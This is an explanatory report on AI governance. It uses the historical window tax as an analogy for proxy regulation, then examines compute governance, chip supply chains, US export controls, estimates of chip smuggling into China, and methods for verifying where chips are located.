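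The number of windows was not a very good proxy for a house's value. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, quote Adam Smith's complaint that a country house renting for £10 a year might have more windows than a London house renting for £500. Officials also had to decide what counted as a window, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

Parliament's rate structure made things worse. From 1747 a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. A house with 10 to 14 paid sixpence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window added 60 pence to the bill, roughly five days' average income. The rate for every window rose again at 15 windows and at 20. Someone with 11 windows could save 66 pence a year by bricking up two.

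To find out whether people did this, Oates and Schwab collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. If the tax did not affect behaviour, the number of homes should not drop suddenly at the points where the rate rose.

| Windows at which the rate rose | Extra tax for that window | Homes with one window fewer | Homes with exactly that number |
|---|---|---|---|
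| 10 | 60 pence | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 51 pence | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 69 pence | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows as well. In a second sample of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. These houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so regional differences in building could explain some of the change. But the historian M. Dorothy George described a similar response across England and Wales. When the tax reached houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

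Tax records show how many windows officials wrote down, which might differ from how many a house had. Householders covered up windows until the collector had gone, and some assessors took bribes. The 1747 law introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each window that anyone reopened without telling the surveyor. Oates and Schwab think this greatly reduced cheating, and chose their main period partly for that reason. Some homes recorded with nine windows may still have had ten, but either way the cut-off changed the number officials counted.

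Households that avoided the tax lost out in other ways. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households and adjusted the model until it roughly matched the records. In the simulation, the tax reduced the average home from 16.2 windows to 14.1, and almost 30 percent of households chose exactly 9 or 14 windows because of it. Beyond the tax itself, households lost the equivalent of 13.4 percent of the revenue. This figure is rough because it depends on an estimate of how strongly people respond to the price of windows, and nobody has checked that estimate against other evidence.

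It also leaves out the effects on health. Landlords paid the tax on city tenements, and many blocked up windows or built rooms without them. A doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families lived with most of the windows bricked up. His diagnosis may have been wrong, but by the 1840s medical officers were petitioning Parliament to abolish the tax, which it did in 1851. People had adjusted their behaviour to the proxy's cut-off for more than 150 years, but the tax had still raised enough money for governments to keep it.

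### When there are only a few taxpayers

These studies describe the average behaviour of hundreds or thousands of people, few of whom had any say in the rules, so they are much less informative about a handful of very large firms. Oates and Schwab could detect bunching because hundreds of homes faced the same rates, but with five firms they would have had no pattern to examine. A large firm can also negotiate with the government over what counts as a window, or move the taxable activity to another subsidiary or country. The model of third-party reporting is more encouraging because large firms have many potential whistleblowers, but it concerns wages, which every employee knows something about. A huge company may be able to keep a secret as well as a family shop could if only a small team knows it.

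The cloud companies that bill OpenAI and Anthropic could report on them much as employers report wages, although a cloud company may also invest in its customer or compete with it. Google has its own chips, so no equivalent outsider could report on it. Governments that use a compute threshold (a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply) as a proxy for a model's risks should expect some developers to plan around it, but they can't estimate how many from data on eighteenth-century houses under the window tax. Mistakes may also be more serious than in taxation, where missing one house in a hundred loses about one percent of revenue. If a safety regulator misses one model in a hundred, that model may be the dangerous one.

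## Why computing power looks easier to govern than data, ideas or people

Many proposals for overseeing AI would have officials count chips. The best-known case for this is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and 16 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. The paper argues that compute strongly influences what AI can do, and that governments can monitor and restrict compute.

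The evidence for compute's influence on AI is mostly historical. From 2010 onward, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, because developers who paid for more of it reliably got better models. Without that link, officials could count chips just as easily but would learn little about AI from the total.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governing compute is feasible. One is that compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, which are hard to hide. For example, Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Some datacenters could still be hidden underground or inside factories, and most large ones also do work unrelated to AI.

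Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. For example, a government that reserves computing time for universities takes it away from other users.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type. Measuring what the chips have done is harder. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that there was no fully standard way to calculate the compute used to produce a finished model.

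Finally, the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. Only a few firms can do some of the steps in making them, and new competitors need many years and a lot of money to catch up. This makes the other three properties more useful, since a government can begin tracking or withholding chips before they spread to thousands of buyers.

### The firms that make AI chips

| Step | What happens | Main firms |
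|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers draw up the processor | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon |
| Lithography equipment | A manufacturer builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML |
| Fabrication | A factory prints the processor onto silicon | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | A factory stacks memory chips that can exchange data with the processor very quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
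| Advanced packaging | A factory joins the processor and memory into one unit | TSMC |
| Assembly | Contractors build the chips into servers | Hon Hai, Wistron |

Nvidia names its main suppliers at most of these steps in its 2026 annual report, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Extreme ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, about the same as a market with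 seven equal firms. A regulator who wants to know who uses the chips would have to deal with this less concentrated market.

Chip design depends less on a single company than Nvidia's share of the GPU market suggests. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for datacenter GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but that figure excludes Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company by the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

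AI chip production is also easier to monitor at some steps than at others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. An official counting advanced processors at TSMC would therefore count mostly chips for phones and other products, while nearly everything at an advanced packaging plant would be for AI.

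*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Neither scheme exists yet, and both would depend on the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, where most of the main firms in the AI chip supply chain are based.

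### The same tests for other inputs

Sastry and colleagues also rated the other inputs, and the trained model that results from them. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
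| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

### Data

A state can see the public websites that developers collect text from, but it can't easily see which pages they kept. The European Union has tried to find out through its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them.

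The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires only a partial account of a model's training data. A company reports the amount of text, images or other material by choosing one of three very broad ranges. It lists large public datasets and names the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. It does not have to give the exact mix of sources, or name privately obtained datasets that are not already publicly known. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and it designed the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, not to show how capable a model is.

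Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many had released updated models. The low number may partly reflect the timetable, since enforcement was not due to start until August 2026 and companies have until August 2027 to publish them for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

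Even a complete set of summaries would be hard to check. Companies write them themselves, and auditors in Denmark found most tax evasion in information that taxpayers had reported themselves. The Commission's AI Office can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether particular works went into a model. Companies have to name the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they used, so website owners could do some of the checking by looking for those names in their visitor logs. The logs would show that a crawler had copied a page, but not that the developer had trained a model on it.

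States would learn little even from an exact count of a developer's data. A million pages of repeated advertisements take up as much storage as a million pages of good explanations but are worth far less for training. Developers can also generate synthetic data whenever they have a model and spare compute.

### Algorithms

A government cannot withdraw a method once it is published. It could keep an unpublished method from spreading, but it would first have to learn that the method exists. Sastry and colleagues expected leading companies to share less about their methods over time, and contrasted OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 with its secrecy about GPT-4.

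In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encrypting messages. A method that fits into a short paper is especially hard to control. A company's training code is longer and relies more on its engineers' experience, so a rival might need months to reproduce it even after a leak.

Officials can count papers or lines of code, but neither shows how much a method improves a model. Researchers instead estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates of this yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, developers could match it two years from now with about 10²⁴ operations on the lowest estimate or 3 × 10²¹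 on the highest, a 400-fold difference. The "medium" rating for how easily algorithms can be quantified therefore seems generous.

### Skilled people

Researchers are easier to find than algorithms because they put their names on papers, change jobs and apply for visas. Governments already influence where researchers work by funding research and education and by granting or refusing student and work visas. But a researcher who cannot leave a country can still explain a method to a colleague abroad, so travel limits control researchers' movements better than the spread of their knowledge.

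Counting researchers is of little use because some contribute far more than others. Citation counts roughly measure a scientist's influence, but they favour older researchers and certain fields. They also miss anyone whose best work stays inside a company.

Barnett suggests that, under an international agreement to restrain AI, governments could keep track of researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so a secret government programme that recruited several of them might attract attention. No government has tried monitoring AI researchers in this way. Researchers could avoid the monitoring by moving to a country that refuses to take part, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Interviews would also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

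Monitoring people also raises objections that don't apply to monitoring machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that privacy, freedom of association and freedom of thought rightly limit what governments can do. People can also withhold their work. Google gave up its US military contract for Project Maven after its employees protested.

### Barley, cassava and AI

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, which governments track because of what people can make with it. Compute can also be compared to barley, whose properties made it easier to tax than cassava. Scott wrote about farming, as did Mayshar and colleagues, so the pairings below are an interpretation of their work, and none is exact.

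| AI input or product | Closest match in farming | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Barley | Officials can count, store and confiscate them | People can eat barley only once, but a chip works for years |
| Public data | Wild plants | Anyone can gather them, and no barn holds the whole supply | Gathering data leaves just as much for others |
| Algorithms | Knowledge of farming | People can teach it to one another, and officials cannot confiscate it | A published method can spread around the world in a day |
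| Skilled people | Farmers | They may be able to leave a demanding ruler | Very few people can advance the most capable models |
| Weights | Cassava in the ground | The owner can keep them out of sight until needed | Weights never run out, and a copy is as good as the original |

Weights are hard to control because a developer who hands over a file may keep a perfect copy. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. He doubts that a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so he thinks governments should act before it is trained.

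An inspector can't tell what an owner plans to do with a full granary or a full datacenter just by looking at it. A tax collector can take a tenth of the barley without knowing its intended use, but a safety regulator needs to know whether 10,000 chips are forecasting the weather or training a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

Better algorithms also let the same chips do more over time. If they cut the compute needed for a task by a factor of three each year, then after two years 10,000 chips can do what would once have taken 90,000. A register of chips would not show this change, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the number of chips it considers worrying.

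Taxation and safety regulation also differ in aim and timing. A ruler who taxes barley wants farmers to grow more of it and can collect after the harvest, while a government worried about dangerous models may want fewer of them and may have to step in before any harm is done. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) would reserve such preventive controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They consider ordinary penalties sufficient for most other misuse of AI.

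The economists' model of the farmer's choice is easier to apply to AI. In the model, farmers give up barley once the tax on it exceeds its advantage in yield. Similarly, a developer facing a rule on large amounts of compute can accept the rule or use less compute. If the largest training runs produce much better models, most developers will probably accept even a strict rule. If smaller runs do almost as well, even a mild rule may push developers towards them. The case for governing compute therefore depends on large training runs keeping their advantage.

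### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a specialist in internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the project of governing AI rests on a mistake. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" is only a label for the latest uses of computing, which depend on devices, networks, data and software that also serve many other purposes. In his view, a government that seriously tried to govern AI would have to control all four, from semiconductor production to the internet, which would greatly harm free expression, competition and innovation. No single state has authority over the whole system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises Mueller's view as the claim that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and considers it the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

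Heim and colleagues proposed exempting small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from any controls. Such a rule needs no definition of AI, because it can apply to chips above a certain speed or clusters above a certain size. Epoch AI's figures for memory and packaging suggest that the hardware for large-scale AI is, for now, fairly distinct from other computing hardware.

The reply works only for risks that come from the largest models. Heim and colleagues concede that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and that controls strict enough to catch them would also catch many harmless ones. Mueller's argument is much stronger for these smaller models, which people can train on hardware with many other uses. It would also become stronger for large models if developers learned to spread training over many ordinary sites, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) treat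 as a serious possibility in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

Mueller's political objection is harder to answer. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from a group that Mueller helped to found, repeats an argument against a worldwide pause in AI development. Rival governments would not trust one another to stop, would not want to open their most advanced computing to foreign inspectors, and would gain from cheating. Even if inspectors reliably caught a powerful state cheating, other states could not make it comply.

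This is a good argument against assuming that visible chips will lead to a treaty. It has less force against measures that don't need a rival's consent, such as a country's reporting rules for its own cloud companies. The US restrictions on chip sales to China, for example, did not depend on China's agreement.

### Which tools are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on compute and rated how close each one is to use. Eight are ready in at least one version, including cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections, export controls and legal duties to report large training runs. Most suit a government that is dealing with companies in its own territory or restricting what its companies sell abroad.

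Rival states would need stronger evidence, and the tools that could provide it are less developed. These include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari based the ratings on published research rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

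Some of the tools that are ready to use also depend on honest users. In one study, software recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their training runs.

Ansari also warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough for the stronger tools to be developed. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Some analysts think the industry is years or even decades from independence, while others point to Chinese chips that are approaching recent Western designs. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) blames US export controls for strengthening China's commitment to making its own chips. A mathematical model that Ansari cites supports a milder version of this claim, in which controls backfire if they are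 too strict but leak if they are too loose. It is unclear how much of China's effort is a response to the controls, since its government might have wanted a domestic industry anyway.

Concentration also gives China some power over other countries. Akimitsu gives production of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, a concentration score of close to 9,800 because China produces almost all of it. Akimitsu also finds that mineral deposits are less concentrated than the refineries that process them, so other countries could reduce their dependence by building refineries. China can likewise reduce its dependence on foreign chipmakers by building factories. US officials would find it much harder to observe and restrict an independent Chinese chip industry, but the Chinese government could still inspect the factories and count their chips.

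## Chips: sales records, smuggling cases and location tests

Few companies design AI chips, so outsiders can make good estimates of the world's total from financial reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of these estimates that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. But financial reports are a poor guide to the chips' locations, which US export controls depend on.

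### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using remarks that executives make to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price

In the year to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80 percent of it came from the H100 and its close relative the H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Prices are uncertain because large customers get discounts and some buy complete servers. The estimate would be 3.3 million chips at an average price of $25,000 and 2.6 million at $32,000.

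In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model had produced estimates of 4.3 million, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million, 15 percent too low. That is a good result for a calculation from public accounts, though Huang was probably rounding his figures.

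Other companies disclose less. For Google's chips, Epoch AI starts from what Broadcom earns on AI hardware and estimates the price of each chip from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Cambricon's annual report gives its total unit sales across all products. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident in its Amazon figures, although Amazon has disclosed how many chips of one model it has.

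Epoch AI estimated the world's total AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and around 20 million by the spring. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

In most of the database's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. For an estimate of one million chips, the true number is therefore probably between about 670,000 and 1.5 million. The count includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, as well as chips they have retired.

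Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out which countries the chips went to. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export controls, which have changed almost every year.

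| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits, which ends sales of the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia had adapted for China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces caps on chip imports for most other countries |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits |
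| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the country caps |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | The United States decides to allow sales of the H200 to China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies and requires licences for exports to five more countries |

Nvidia responded to the limits by designing chips that stayed just below them. This was legal, and for a time the adapted chips made up about 15 percent of its sales. China bought almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, before the licence requirement. At about $12,000 each, that would be 1.5 million chips, but the H20 is so much slower than the H100 that together they equal only about 220,000 H100s. The limits greatly reduced the compute China got for its money, though they did not stop the trade.

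The country caps of January 2025 would have rationed chips directly. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), BIS gave every chip a score for "total processing performance", which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s.

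*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the H200 decision helps Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term. China's drive to build its own chips does not appear to have slowed, although the decision's supposed long-term benefit was to keep Chinese companies using American ones.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent computing time on restricted chips in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any datacenter that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand,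 unless the buyer belongs to a US company. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

The industry reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Datacenter operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

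### The known smuggling cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dozen alleged cases from US indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say the front company could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of the servers went to China.

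The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or on their way to another site. US lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

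Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the known smuggling cases are a minimum for the total. But Epoch AI calls its list neither a floor nor a ceiling, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. A minimum based only on admitted facts would be tiny, because the one plea agreement that Epoch AI cites covers 1,776 chips.

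US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can provide strong evidence about one delivery, but officials have to suspect that delivery first.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody detected

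Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Their combined computing power would equal that of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

The estimate combines two calculations. One takes the known cases, discounts them for doubtful allegations, and divides by the share of smuggling that is discovered. A simplified version shows how much the result depends on that share. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 100 percent of the Supermicro servers and 0 to 100 percent of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Taking the midpoint of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Discounting that by 20 percent for inaccurate reporting leaves about 152,000.

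| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Accepting every allegation in full would nearly double these totals, while assuming the lowest detection rate instead of the highest would multiply them by eight. New indictments therefore do little to narrow the estimate unless they also include evidence of how much smuggling investigators usually miss.

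Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60), with a middle value of about 25 percent. It drew partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals through the accounts. This is reasonable, but uncaught smugglers may differ from those who left a paper trail.

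The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, and sellers advertise for customers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Sales per seller are much less certain, and Epoch AI's estimates range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000 chips a year. At 12,000 each, it would be 900,000. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

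The first method gives a middle estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent, because some of the same chips and newspaper investigations appear in both. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which gives a narrower interval than either has alone. That interval is too narrow if the estimates are both too high or both too low.

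This estimate is related to two earlier ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its evidence included data from online listings, which it described as patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* then used the CNAS model to estimate 216,000 chips for 2025, and Epoch AI also took much of its market calculation from CNAS. Because the three models are connected, their similar results are weaker evidence than similar results from three independent investigations would be.

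### What customs records add

Trade statistics are a more independent source, because officials collect them for other purposes. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An importer in China breaks no Chinese law and so has little reason to hide the goods, but an exporter in Malaysia may have a strong reason to.

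Such mismatches often have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, largely because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent first. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that no rule restricts, so the team looked at prices. Servers that arrived in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary machines. For comparison, a server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000 in 2023.

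They conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW in total have ended up in China. This figure comes partly from private data that outsiders cannot check, and converting it into H100-equivalents requires knowing the mix of chips. The price evidence is public and fairly persuasive. It shows that expensive AI servers crossed the border, but not who used them or whether each one needed a licence.

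### Resellers and inspectors

Feldgoise gives two reasons why officials lose track of chips. Most are made outside the United States, so American investigators cannot easily watch or stop a shipment. Chip designers also often don't sell directly to the final user, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller first.

Each of these firms could in principle report to the government, as employers and banks report to the tax office, but a small trading company set up for a few deals has hardly any employees who could expose a false record, and its owners profit from keeping quiet. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then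 sends them on to China. By the time anyone asks questions, the company may no longer exist. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

BIS also sends officials abroad to check that exported goods are where they should be. These visits supplement licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations. A visit can show whether a particular server is in a particular room, but BIS has very few staff for the number of sites.

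Inspectors also need to check the right things. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The inspection was meant to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly.

### Chips that US controls do not reach

None of this applies to chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. BIS cannot license a sale from Huawei to a Chinese cloud company, inspect the building where the chips are installed or require tracking software. It can only slow production, by restricting the machines and components that Chinese factories buy abroad.

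Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by theoretical speed, partly because official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip had paused.

The distinction between foreign and Chinese chips is also not always clear. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), refers to allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. An analyst who counted only diverted Nvidia servers would miss these chips.

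China still has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But as Chinese chip production grows, even a perfect record of Nvidia chips would cover a shrinking share of China's compute.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification checks whether a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be after it is sold. The leading proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

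A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip over the internet. The chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key in its hardware, so the server knows which chip has answered. The server measures how long the exchange took. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

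If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the landmark server is in Singapore, this rules out China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, and replies to other landmark servers could narrow this down.

The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a chip 200 km away might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. A quick reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a nearby chip on a busy network. No reply at all could mean that the chip is in China or that its owner has switched it off for repairs. Officials would have to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate.

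The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark server there would not show which country the chip was in. A reply within one millisecond, which limits the distance to 100 km, would show that the chip was in Vietnam, but only chips very close to the server could reply that quickly.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is harder to falsify than GPS and, though much less precise, is precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are also too weak to get through datacenter walls. The institute's researchers think a software update for existing chips might cost less than $1 million. They estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100s with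 servers rented from Google, which suggests some of this equipment may not need to be new.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five types of location verification.

| Type of method | Meets all of CSET's criteria |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | No |
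| Video inspection | No |
| Inventory management software | No |
| Geolocation by signal delay | Yes |
| Geolocation by GPS or by the networks a chip connects to | No |

The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. None of the rejected methods was secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. An earlier IAPS report, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, was more favourable to video and included it among the methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

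The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, signal timing and physical inspections, could be expected to find per dollar. Signal timing did at least as well as inspections in every scenario. The researchers therefore prefer timing, supplemented by inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. They would let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria.

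Because the result holds in every scenario, it does not depend on one particular guess about costs or smuggling rates. But it comes from simulated chips, and no government has run either method on a large scale. It also ranks the two methods without showing that either would catch most smugglers.

Feldgoise says signal timing has serious limitations. He expects it to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but thinks the size of that effect cannot be known. He says enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and should aim to find and break up the large rings.

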